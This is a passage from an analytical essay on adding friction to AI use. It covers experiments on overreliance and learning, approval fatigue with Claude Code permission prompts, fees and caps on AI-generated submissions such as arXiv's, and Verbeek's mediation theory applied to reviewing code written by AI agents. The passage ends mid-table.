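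People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also looked less often in biology, where nobody had scored well enough to see the second button. They may have concluded from the messages that the model was weak in general, or they may have become more confident in themselves. Their estimates of the model's accuracy did fall across all four topics.

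This spillover is a problem because nobody had outscored the model on biology. Friction that discourages unnecessary use of AI in one area may also discourage people from getting useful help in another. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the extra click from that of the message, which told people something new about their own ability. It measured how often people consulted the AI, which is a poor guide to overreliance because some participants clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they had already worked out.

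### A tutor that gives hints

Overreliance also causes harm later, because people who let an AI do a task may never learn to check its work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025) with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute sessions, teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or computers.

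The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Some also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Others had a tutor version of the same model, told to give hints rather than the answer. Its instructions also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Compared with classes that had no AI | Practice score | Exam score |
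|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The tutor therefore avoided the harm, but it did not teach students more than a textbook did. It is also unclear from the study how much of the difference between the tutor and the plain chatbot came from friction, because the tutor was both less likely to give answers away and more accurate. The plain chatbot was right only about half the time on the practice problems.

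An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" If the chatbot's mistakes had been the main cause of the harm, students should have done worst on exam questions that matched the practice problems it tended to get wrong. The researchers detected no such effect from its logical errors, but found weak evidence of one from its arithmetic errors. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and might tempt students to rely on it more.

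Students with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A school that relied on student feedback would therefore have learned very little about either tool.

Chen and Gero found a similar pattern in a much smaller study. They asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with a standard chatbot, with six versions that added friction, and with no AI. Afterwards, people could recall about 38% of what they had written with the standard chatbot, 78% of what they had written with a version that replied only with questions, and 88% of what they had written alone.

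### Approving without reading

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, and a prompt that catches someone's attention the first time may not do so the hundredth time. The best field evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

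*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without thinking, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

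Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with an automated check that lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the decline comes from comparing different people, some of whom may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. But even early on, before testers had much time to tire of the prompts, five in six approved a dangerous command.

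People paid more attention to other requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. They may have wanted a different feature rather than spotted a danger, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that people will stop and judge a proposal when it concerns something they care about.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. In the study, that check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. When an automated check can recognise the danger, relying on it may be safer than asking a tired person to approve every step.

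### Extra work and uneven benefits

Friction can also take more time than the AI saves. All six of Chen and Gero's friction designs increased people's workload compared with the standard chatbot, and all six took longer on average than writing the paragraph without AI. One design required a prompt of at least 20 words and returned a reply about half as long. A participant complained of having to write 100 words to get 50 back. Another design blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at once, which took both hands and made it hard to scroll.

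Some participants got around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, although the software was supposed to reject repetition. Another made prompts long enough by pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies, which the software mistakenly counted as the user's own contribution.

The benefits may go mostly to people who need them least. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among people who scored low, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But on the easier part of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts.

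In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, one participant copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, and rejected the friction outright when the researchers added it. Another coped with it at first but gave up in the last round. These are only two cases, but they suggest that optional friction will miss many of the people it is meant to help, because those who rely most heavily on the AI may be the first to turn it off.

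### A test for the review software

These results favour using friction sparingly in the code-review example. Suppose 20 of the 100 changes Firm A merges each week touch personal data. The company that sells the review software could add friction to those 20 and let an automated check screen the other 80. Careful reading would then take 10 hours a week instead of 50.

For each of the 20 changes, the software would first show the engineer the code without the AI agent's summary. Once the engineer had marked the line most likely to cause harm and named a test that could expose the problem, the summary would appear and the approve button would unlock. Engineers would form their own view before seeing the agent's, as some participants in the meal experiment did. The step would add a good deal of work for engineers who would otherwise skip reading the code, but little for the others. An engineer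 could still ask another AI to choose the line and suggest the test.

The vendor therefore needs evidence that reviewers are checking the code before approving it. Approval rates cannot provide it, because one would expect a rate of 97% whether the reviewers were careless or the agents were excellent. A person or a program could fill in the boxes without checking the code. A long reading time may mean that the engineer stepped away from the screen.

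Planted flaws are a better test, as long as the vendor removes before release any that the engineers miss. The vendor would need to assign flawed changes at random to the new step or the ordinary button, so that any difference comes from the design. It should also count the good changes that engineers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every flaw.

Suppose the vendor plants two flaws a week under each design for 20 weeks, and the results look like this:

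| Planted flaws caught | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New step | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 40 |
| Ordinary button | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 12 of 40 |

Over the whole period, engineers catch twice as many flaws with the new step, a difference too large to be chance. But nearly all of the benefit comes in the first ten weeks, so a trial that ended then would have overstated the step's long-term value. In the second half, engineers catch only two more flaws with the new step than with the ordinary button, which could easily be luck, and Firm A is still paying for the extra time.

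## Friction that limits how much AI-made material is sent

Engineers may stop paying attention to a prompt they have seen a hundred times. A fee or a cap does not rely on attention, so it does not wear off in the same way. A fee leads people to send fewer messages, applications or reports, and a cap limits the number directly. This kind of friction matters more now that AI has removed most of the effort of writing, which used to limit how much people sent.

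### A price for sending email

The idea dates from the early days of junk email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a "moderately hard" puzzle before anyone would accept its message. They thought that email was so cheap, and so easy to send to many people at once, that it "all but invite[d] abuse" (quoted in Bitcoin Magazine).

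One of their puzzles uses square roots in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after a division. In a toy version, the sender must find a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Finding an answer such as 6 takes a search, but the receiver can check it with one multiplication, since 36 is 23 plus 13. Real puzzles use far larger numbers. Each puzzle also depends on the particular request, so a sender cannot reuse an old answer.

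Suppose a puzzle takes ten seconds. Someone who sends 20 emails a day uses 200 seconds of computer time and may never notice. A spammer sending a million emails needs 116 days on the same machine.

Requiring senders' computers to solve a puzzle is unfair to people with slow computers. *Pricing via Processing* led to later work on this problem, including *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, which uses a puzzle whose solving time depends on how fast a computer reads its memory. A television set-top box took only about four times as long to solve it as a workstation whose processor ran at 13 times the clock speed.

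### When a good application costs nothing

The effort of writing used to limit what people sent, a little like the puzzle. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can signal quality. Suppose a tailored job application raises a programmer's expected earnings by $5, and writing it takes $2 worth of effort for a skilled programmer and $8 worth for an unskilled one. Only the skilled programmer will send one, so an employer can infer skill from the application. If AI reduces the effort to ten cents' worth for each, both will send one and the employer can no longer infer skill from it.

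*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the worker had tailored them to the job. Proposals copied almost word for word from the worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

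| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a clearly better proposal | $26 | $15 |

The first three rows are measurements, and the dollar figures are estimates from employers' hiring decisions. "Clearly better" means one standard deviation higher. The "after" figures come from the last four months of the data, except for the number of applications. By these estimates, employers still gave some weight to a tailored proposal in 2024, but much less than before.

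They had good reason to, because after ChatGPT's release a higher score no longer predicted that a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with it, those that took longer to write tended to score lower. Other changes in the market could explain part of the pattern, but average scores rose sharply just when the tool arrived.

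Galdin and Silbert's best-known figures, about which workers get hired, come from a simulation. They fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and then removed the written proposals, so that workers competed on price and visible characteristics such as reputation. Without the proposals, simulated employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not easily win on price, and employers could tell little about workers' ability from their visible characteristics.

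The simulation probably overstates the damage so far, because it assumes that proposals become worthless and nothing replaces them, whereas employers can look at other evidence. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com. They found that the tool improved weaker writers' letters most and that employers shifted towards work histories, a shift Vaccari (2026) notes in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in a podcast episode, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, that AI can even make skill easier to see under some conditions.

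### The arXiv cap

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen what they send. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two submissions a month across all subjects. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not. A limit of three active submissions at a time had existed since 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a mathematics forum.

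In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) gives arXiv's reasons for its submission cap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, and moderators restricted the few people who went well above it. AI has made that limit unclear. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

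arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks. Gault (2026) lists several measures that arXiv had already tried. In the year before the cap, it restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for people who submitted AI "slop".

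Despite the author cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by almost 3% a month on average over the previous two years, and growth at that rate would have put October at about 41,500. The total therefore gives no sign that the cap slowed submissions.

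The total can rise even with a cap on how many papers each person sends. At two papers each, about 21,000 people could produce October's total, and the cap doesn't affect someone who was going to send only one. AI may be bringing in new authors as well as helping existing ones write more. People can also get around the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would have different co-authors submit their papers, and a business that sells fake papers could do the same.

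The cap may still have prevented a larger rise. Suppose 500 people would each have sent ten papers in October. The cap would have stopped 4,000 of them, and without it arXiv would have received about 46,000 papers in total. Nobody can tell from one monthly total whether this happened. Better evidence would be the number of papers per submitter, the share that moderators rejected, and how long authors waited. Those figures would also be a closer measure of whether the cap protected moderators' time, which was arXiv's purpose.

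The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap burdens the wrong people, such as a laboratory that finishes three papers at once or a student posting thesis chapters. If a small share of authors causes the problem, Avasthi argues, arXiv should target them. The complaint is fair, but moderators could already restrict individual authors at their discretion, and doing so took up the time that arXiv was short of. Avasthi proposes instead that arXiv give faster treatment to papers that link to their data, code and record of AI use. Honest researchers produce that material anyway, while someone with no real study would have to fake it. This test would restore the difference in effort that Spence's theory requires, as long as AI does not also make convincing fake data easy to produce.

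SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, has limited submissions by identity and topic. It required submitters to link an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers, and paused new papers about AI for 90 days, with exceptions such as papers that journals had already accepted. Its *Moderation Policy* says that people often mass-produce AI papers to create fictional identities, which explains why SocArXiv wants to know who is submitting. An ORCID is free, so the requirement is a modest obstacle. The pause was harder to get around, but it also kept out good papers on the topic.

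### A fee for bug reports

In the code-review example, suppose Firm A also pays outsiders $500 for each genuine security flaw they report. An engineer needs 30 minutes to check each report. One sender uses AI to produce 1,000 reports a month at ten cents each, and two of them are genuine. A careful researcher sends two reports a month, each costing $100 in work, and one of them is genuine. Firm A then charges senders $5 per report.

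| Sender's monthly result | No fee | $5 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Mass sender, 1,000 reports | $900 gain | $4,100 loss |
| Careful researcher, 2 reports | $300 gain | $290 gain |

The mass sender stops, which saves Firm A 500 hours of checking a month, and the careful researcher loses $10. In general, a report is worth sending if the chance that it is genuine, multiplied by the reward, is greater than the cost of writing it plus the fee. If a report costs ten cents to write, the $5 fee deters anyone whose reports are genuine less than about 1% of the time.

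The right fee depends on how good the AI is. If one in 50 of the mass sender's reports were genuine, each report would earn $10 on average and the fee would no longer stop the sender. Firm A would learn of 20 real flaws a month and spend 25 hours checking reports for each one it found. It might well consider that worthwhile for a serious flaw. A strict cap would shut out the genuine reports along with the junk, much as Avasthi worries that arXiv's cap will hold back scientists who use AI well.

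The fee is harder on people with little money. A student with $20 to spare can send only four reports before waiting for a reward, and someone without a bank card may be unable to pay. Refunding the fee for every honest report would reduce the cost but would not help people who cannot pay in advance. Firm A could instead make the first report from each account free, but the mass sender would then open 1,000 accounts and send one free report from each.

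If every report carries a fee, extra accounts do not help the mass sender, because 1,000 reports cost $5,000 however many accounts they come from. A cap is much easier to evade. If Firm A dropped the fee and allowed two reports per account each month, the mass sender would need 500 accounts, and each would bring in $1.80 a month. The cap would work only if an account cost more than that to open and run. Endorsements and identity checks raise the cost, but they can also exclude honest newcomers who have no contacts or identity documents. This makes it difficult to protect poor senders while keeping out people with many accounts.

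### Who has a reason to add the friction

Firm A can introduce its fee without anyone else's agreement, and the firm starts saving time in the first month. arXiv also changed its rule without persuading any AI company. If the mass sender turns to Firm B, Firm B has a reason to charge a fee too. Competition could then spread the redesign, although until Firm B acted, the junk would only have moved there from Firm A.

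By contrast, if a company that sells AI writing tools limited each customer to ten bug reports a month, Firm A would get most of the benefit. The company's own customers would bear the inconvenience and could switch to a rival with no limit. Freelancer.com's position is mixed because it serves employers but also includes its AI writing tool in memberships that cost workers at least $10 a month. A limit on the tool might help employers but make those memberships harder to sell.

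Vaccari's model supports the worry about sellers. In the model, people of high or low ability use AI to produce something like a job application, and a receiver tries to judge their ability from it. When two or more companies offer the same existing technology, competition pushes the membership fee to zero and the price of use down to the cost of computing. A company that added a surcharge to discourage mass use would have trouble keeping it. A monopoly might not solve the problem either, since it may earn most by charging for membership and pricing use below cost. These results concern prices in a simplified market, but a cap or a delay would also make a seller's product less attractive.

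Receivers do not always gain from friction, however. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers were worse off without written proposals, but employers were very slightly better off because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers. An employer in that market would have little reason to pay for a better test of ability. But the simulation kept the number of applicants fixed, so it left out the work of sorting through twice as many applications, which is the part of the problem that a fee or cap addresses most directly.

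Receivers also compete for good senders. A careful researcher who dislikes Firm A's fee might report flaws only to companies that charge nothing, and Firm A would then miss useful reports. arXiv can be stricter because many researchers want their papers there, while a new preprint server with the same cap might receive fewer good papers.

Stricter tests can also fail when AI companies respond to them. Vaccari considers a receiver that asks for more evidence of a kind AI cannot easily produce, such as a longer supervised work trial. In some cases, a monopoly seller of AI help responds by changing its product and prices to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. The weaker applicants can then match the stronger ones, and the receiver learns less than before.

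## Designing for how a technology changes its users

Fees and caps discourage or limit an action without changing what people think the action is. But people who use a product for a long time may come to see the task itself differently. An engineer who receives finished changes all week, each with a tidy summary and an approve button, may start to think that reviewing a change means approving it. Mediation-aware design aims to anticipate such shifts, and much of its theory comes from Peter-Paul Verbeek, the philosopher of technological mediation.

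### Ethics by other means

Engineering ethics has usually dealt with whether a product has an acceptable purpose and works safely. Verbeek argues that this misses how a product affects people even when it works as planned. Revolving doors keep out draughts, as their designers intended, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs. People throw away a plastic coffee cup because it does not survive repeated washing, but they wash and reuse a porcelain one. Since ethics is about how to act, and products help determine how people act, designers are doing "ethics by other means", usually without noticing.

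Designers can check a planned product for unwanted effects. More ambitiously, they can build in effects that seem desirable, as the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis recommended in 1995. Achterhuis complained that some environmentalists wanted people to reflect morally on everything, even the length of a shower, which would make ordinary life impossible. A water-saving showerhead reduces water use without requiring people to think about it.

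Verbeek's argument gives designers a good reason to anticipate how a technology will change its users, because designers who ignore these effects will still cause them. The argument does not establish which effects designers should want.

Its philosophical basis is more contested. Verbeek's 2011 book *Moralizing Technology* located moral agency in combinations of people and things instead of in people alone. Several philosophers debated the book in a 2012 symposium, which opens with Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. Martin Peterson objected that the Matterhorn also shapes the experience of people who climb it, and nobody thinks that makes the mountain morally interesting. Ibo van de Poel pointed out that laws shape behaviour and are open to moral criticism without being moral agents. Verbeek replied that neither things nor people have moral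 agency on their own. Designers can leave this dispute open, since van de Poel largely agreed with the practical advice even though he doubted the theory of agency.

### Predicting a product's influence

In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, Verbeek (2013) turned the argument into a procedure in which designers first identify where a product acts on people. A turnstile acts on them physically. A navigation system that beeps at a speeding driver acts through information, which Verbeek calls cognitive influence. A reliable train service that leads commuters to leave their cars at home acts through their surroundings, which is contextual influence.

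Designers then consider how strong the influence is and how easily people notice it. Verbeek takes this classification from a 2011 article he wrote with the design researchers Nynke Tromp and Paul Hekkert.

| | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to notice** | Persuasive: a car beeps until the driver puts on a seat belt | Coercive: a speed bump |
| **Hard to notice** | Seductive: a coffee machine in the hall gets colleagues talking | Decisive: a building has no lift, so people use the stairs |

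Finally, designers look at what the product changes. It may alter how individuals act, what they experience, a group's practices or its shared way of understanding things. A digital whiteboard, for example, affects how a teacher presents a lesson, how the class learns and what part the pupils play. Three places, four forms and four areas of life make 48 combinations. The list is meant to help designers imagine possible effects rather than predict them, and FutureLearn's *Anticipating the Moral Dimensions of Technology-in-design*, a short online lesson, teaches it that way.

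Once designers have a list of likely effects, they judge them in four steps. First, they weigh the arguments for and against the influence they intend. Second, they do the same for influence they do not intend. Third, they consider whether the form of influence is acceptable, since many people would accept a road layout that subtly slows drivers but object to a shop that used smells to make customers overspend. Last, they consider the outcomes, which may differ from the plan, as when speed bumps attract skateboarders.

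Verbeek applies this to COPD.com, a Dutch system for people with a chronic lung disease who must exercise enough to slow the disease without overdoing it. Sensors on the body track activity and physical condition, and a website gives advice. A conventional ethical review would check whether the system is safe, reliable and not too intrusive, while Verbeek looks at what it might do to patients' lives. People who monitor themselves constantly may come to see everything they do in medical terms. They gain control over their treatment, but may also get the blame when it goes wrong. Nurses may spend less time talking to patients and more time keeping the system running.

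In response, designers could stop patients from checking their condition more than twice a day and require regular visits to a nurse or doctor. Verbeek offers these as possibilities and does not report testing either. They might have drawbacks, since a patient who felt worse in the evening might already have used both checks.

The quality of this work depends on the designer's predictions. A designer can make them by imagining how people will live with a product, as the Dutch design collective Eternally Yours did when it set out to reduce waste by making things people would want to keep. One of its designers, Sigrid Smits, covered a couch in velour with a stitched pattern that appears only as the fabric wears, so the couch becomes more interesting with age. Verbeek expects owners to grow attached to such furniture, but he bases this on the design rather than on a count of how many couches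 people kept.

Designers can also use constructive technology assessment, in which they meet users, companies and pressure groups during a product's development and change the product in response to what they hear. Verbeek would add the product's likely influence on people to the agenda, because a meeting about what each group wants may never cover it. More participants will probably think of more effects, though Verbeek accepts that they will not think of all of them.

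### When a product changes the value it protects

Value sensitive design (VSD) works best if stakeholders' values stay the same once people start using the product. Verbeek's case of ultrasound shows how those values may change. Nobody developed ultrasound to change decisions about abortion. But once a scan could reveal a serious condition, expectant parents had to decide what to do about it, and even turning down a scan became a choice they could feel responsible for. If designers had interviewed parents about responsibility beforehand, the answers would hardly have covered a decision that did not yet exist.

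A harder case is a product that changes the meaning of the value its designers set out to protect. Google Glass, glasses with a small display and a camera, is a good candidate. Kudina and Verbeek published a case study of it in 2019. Børsen (2020), in *Bridging Critical Constructivism and Postphenomenology at Techno-Anthropology*, classes it as a technology that people look through and read from at the same time. A bystander cannot easily tell what the wearer is doing.

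Suppose the maker of similar glasses interviews bystanders, who say privacy in a café means that strangers do not record them. The maker cannot promise that, so it adds a light that shows when the camera is on. Five years later, many people wear the glasses and everyone knows about the light. The maker repeats the interviews, and bystanders now say privacy means knowing when someone is recording. By that standard the product protects privacy very well, although strangers record people far more often than before. The maker has followed VSD correctly both times, but the second interviews are misleading because the product has changed the standard people use to judge it.

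The maker could keep the first definition and measure the product against both it and the newer one. But the older definition isn't necessarily better, because people sometimes learn from a technology that they were worried about the wrong thing. Verbeek argues that no one can settle the matter from a neutral position, because technology has already shaped the ideas that critics use to judge it. Drawing on Michel Foucault, Verbeek proposes that people investigate an influence from within, by working out where it comes from, what it does and whether it could be different. This helps people notice a change in values, but it gives them no rule for deciding whether the change is an improvement. VSD has much the same gap when designers have to rank values.

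### From reviewing to approving

Before Firm A had AI agents, its engineers reviewed their colleagues' code. A reviewer could ask why a colleague had chosen one approach over another, and the colleague might admit to being unsure about part of it. An agent submits a finished change with a fluent summary. Don Ihde, the American philosopher on whose work Verbeek builds, observed that instruments amplify some aspects of the world and reduce others. An infrared camera, for example, shows whether a tree is healthy but loses most of what the naked eye can see. Similarly, the review screen highlights the finished result but omits the alternatives the agent rejected and the parts it never tested, so the engineer can do little except accept or refuse the change.

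This first affects how individuals think, but it can spread to the whole firm. New engineers learn from their colleagues that a review takes a minute. After two years, "reviewed" in the firm's records means that somebody clicked the button, and when a manager asks whether staff reviewed every change, they honestly say yes. It is uncertain whether this happens in real firms. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, but that does not show whether their idea of the task has changed.

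If this is the problem, locking the approve button will not solve it, because engineers may come to treat filling in the box as the review. The vendor would do better to change how the software presents the agent's work.

| Redesign | Effect it is meant to counter | Form of influence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes two approaches, and the engineer picks one before it writes any code | Engineers see the work only once it is finished | Coercive |
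| The screen opens on the parts of the change that the agent did not test | A polished summary hides doubtful code | Seductive |
| The firm's records list "read" and "approved" separately | "Reviewed" comes to mean "approved" | Persuasive |

Evidence for the first redesign is mixed. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people engage more while a choice is still open. But Ghosh and colleagues found no detectable benefit from making people answer questions about an AI's plan. Engineers might also pick whichever approach the agent listed first.

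Separate records would be easy to add and would not slow anyone down. If engineers read only the 20 changes a week that touch personal data, the records would list the other 80 as approved but unread. Firm A might accept this because an automated check screens those 80, but it would at least be deciding deliberately. The feature could be unpopular with managers, who may not want a file that shows how little their staff read.

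The vendor can use planted flaws to measure how many errors engineers catch, but it needs another test to find out whether their idea of reviewing has changed. It could give 20 engineers a change that spans ten files, ask them simply to "review" it, and count the files each one opens. A year later it could repeat the test with a similar change. If the average has fallen from eight files to three, the engineers now count less work as a review, even if they all say they are as careful as ever. The vendor should run the same test at a firm that kept the old screen, because engineers might also open fewer files once they learn that the agents have improved.

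### Whether designers can foresee use

Ihde doubts that designers can do any of this reliably. He calls the belief that a designer's intentions determine how people use a thing the "designer fallacy". The typewriter, for example, began as equipment to help blind people write. In the symposium, Ihde argued that technologies have too many possible uses, and people too often use them in ways designers did not intend, for any simple guide to work, which leaves people to muddle through.

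Verbeek conceded the point about unpredictability but replied that designers can still make an "educated guess", and that they have a duty to try once they know that products have such effects. This is reasonable, but a guess is useful only if it is more accurate than what the designer would have assumed anyway, and neither side offered figures on how often such predictions come true. A list of 48 combinations helps designers think of possible effects but does little to show which are likely. A vendor could test its own guesses by writing them down before release, with a probability for each, and checking them a year later.

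Software also differs from a couch because it can be changed after release. An update to the agent can make last month's prediction worthless, which strengthens Ihde's case. But the vendor can also change the review screen, so it doesn't have to get the design right the first time. Van de Poel has proposed treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, and Verbeek agrees that design always involves experiment. Getting consent for such an experiment is difficult, because the engineers at Firm A can be told about it, but the people whose data the firm holds will probably never hear of it.

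### Whether steering people is acceptable

Even a designer who could predict these effects might have no right to exploit them. When Achterhuis proposed building morality into devices, Dutch critics answered that people steered by technology do not act freely, so their behaviour has no moral worth. They also saw a threat to democracy, because designers would be deciding questions that belong to politicians and voters.

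Verbeek's first answer is that laws restrict freedom too, and few people think a ban on murder insults their dignity. Verbeek adds that products influence people whether or not anyone plans it, so designers may as well aim for a good influence. This second point is weaker than it looks, because a person can accept that some influence is unavoidable and still object when somebody else deliberately chooses its direction, particularly if the influence is hard to notice.

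One compromise, recommended in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*, is to steer people gently and always let them opt out. Verbeek rejects it because it treats people as separate from technology and free to step outside its influence. For Verbeek, freedom means understanding how a technology affects you and taking an active part in shaping that effect. Peterson compared this redefinition to the Newspeak of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *Mediation in design for values* (2015), a handbook chapter, still treats the conflict with users' autonomy as an open question.

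There is a better answer to the objection that products, unlike laws, do not come from a democratic process. Verbeek admits this difference, but designers who avoid thinking about how their products shape behaviour will still shape it, with no one else involved. Bringing users and other affected groups into the design process gives them at least some say.

The code-review example raises a fairly mild worry about autonomy, because Firm A pays its engineers and may tell them how to work, as long as it does so openly. The vendor should therefore explain why the screen opens on untested code, which would turn a seductive influence into a persuasive one. A right to opt out is harder to defend here than in Thaler and Sunstein's examples, because an engineer who opts out of careful reading may harm strangers, whereas someone who ignores a nudge towards salad bears most of the consequences themselves.

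### Ownership and profit

The most important objection for structural risk is that Verbeek's theory deals with people and products but largely leaves out who owns the products and how they make money. Kaplan (2009), in *What things still don't do*, criticised Verbeek for neglecting the conditions in which people make things and the politics of designing and using them. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg was kinder in a 2009 review of Verbeek's *What Things Do*, but called its synthesis "a starting point rather than a destination".

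Feenberg argues in *Critical Constructivism* that capitalism is a structure that determines how much power different people have over technology, and that it cannot be explained by adding up individual techniques or relationships. On Feenberg's reading of Marx, markets force owners to act in certain ways or go out of business, whatever their motives. Under that pressure, managers at Firm A could sincerely want their engineers to read the code, understand how the screen discourages it, and still keep the screen because Firm B ships sooner. Feenberg nonetheless sees room for redesign, arguing that technologies could take other forms if the people they affect had more say in choosing them.

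Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) trace the focus on individual products to Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artefacts Have Politics?" (1980), which encouraged philosophers to study particular artefacts instead of technology in general. *Do artefacts have political economy?* (Birch, 2024), a conference paper that led to a journal article in 2025, extends Winner's question to economics. Birch distinguishes technologies that have a political economy built in, such as online advertising systems, from those that are merely compatible with one, such as AI. If Birch is right, this is moderately good news for redesign, because while an advertising system that stopped serving advertisers would lose its purpose, a coding agent can be useful under many kinds of ownership and pricing.

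Defenders of mediation theory can reply that its critics need it too. In *Democratic Potentialities and Toxic Actualities*, Gertz (2020) argues that Feenberg's approach reveals what technologies could do politically but cannot explain what they actually do without help from Verbeek's school. Close attention to objects also need not ignore power, since Robert Rosenberger's *Callous Objects* (2017) examined designs directed against homeless people. Børsen suggests combining mediation theory with Feenberg's theory by applying both to a model that covers individuals, institutions and society.

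Another reply is to widen the theory beyond single devices. In 2019, Ciano Aydin, Margoth González Woge and Verbeek proposed treating technology as an environment that people live in as well as a set of things they use. This helps with Firm A, where the review screen is one of several influences. A designer who studied only the button would miss other possible influences, such as a wall display that ranks teams by how many changes they merge, or a release calendar that leaves no time for reading.

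But describing the surroundings does not explain why they persist. Firm A may keep the ranking because investors compare its output with Firm B's, and studying what engineers see in the office would not reveal that. Verbeek's 2013 procedure has a related limit. It sensibly leaves out the influence of technology in general, because designers only design particular things. Nobody designs the race between A and B either, so a designer following the procedure has no obvious place to consider it.

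Work on language models is divided in the same way. Longo and Kudina's study of people who ask a chatbot to describe them moves from private use to shared standards. boyd (2026), in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, starts with the political and economic project that sustains AI systems, introducing a paper written with Janet Vertesi, Alex Taylor and Ben Shestakofsky that tries to separate the systems from that project. They argue that the funders and developers of AI are building a world that preserves their own networks of wealth and power.

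A designer can account for some of this by adding the product's income to the list of things that shape it. Suppose the vendor charges $2 for each merged change, so Firm A pays $200 a week. If the new screen leads engineers to merge only 80 changes a week, the vendor loses $40 a week and has a reason to bring back the old screen. A flat fee would remove that reason, but Firm A would still merge 20 fewer changes a week than Firm B.

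## Two arguments that redesign cannot counter competitive pressure

Two arguments suggest that redesign cannot counter competition like that between Firms A and B. The first is that total risk may hardly change if only Firm A reads its code carefully. The second is that Firm A may not keep reading carefully for long. Each argument holds in only some cases, and simple arithmetic helps to identify those cases.

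### How much one company can change

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume rather than show that one agent's better behaviour leaves risk roughly unchanged. They conclude that many significant risks from AI need coordinated action. In their clearest example, Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would accept autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

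How much one company's redesign can achieve depends on how separate harms combine. Consider a hypothetical company with 25% of all chatbot users. Suppose every user causes the same amount of harm, and the company's redesign removes all the harm its own users cause.

| How the harm arises | What follows the redesign | Total harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harms add up | All the company's users stay | 25% |
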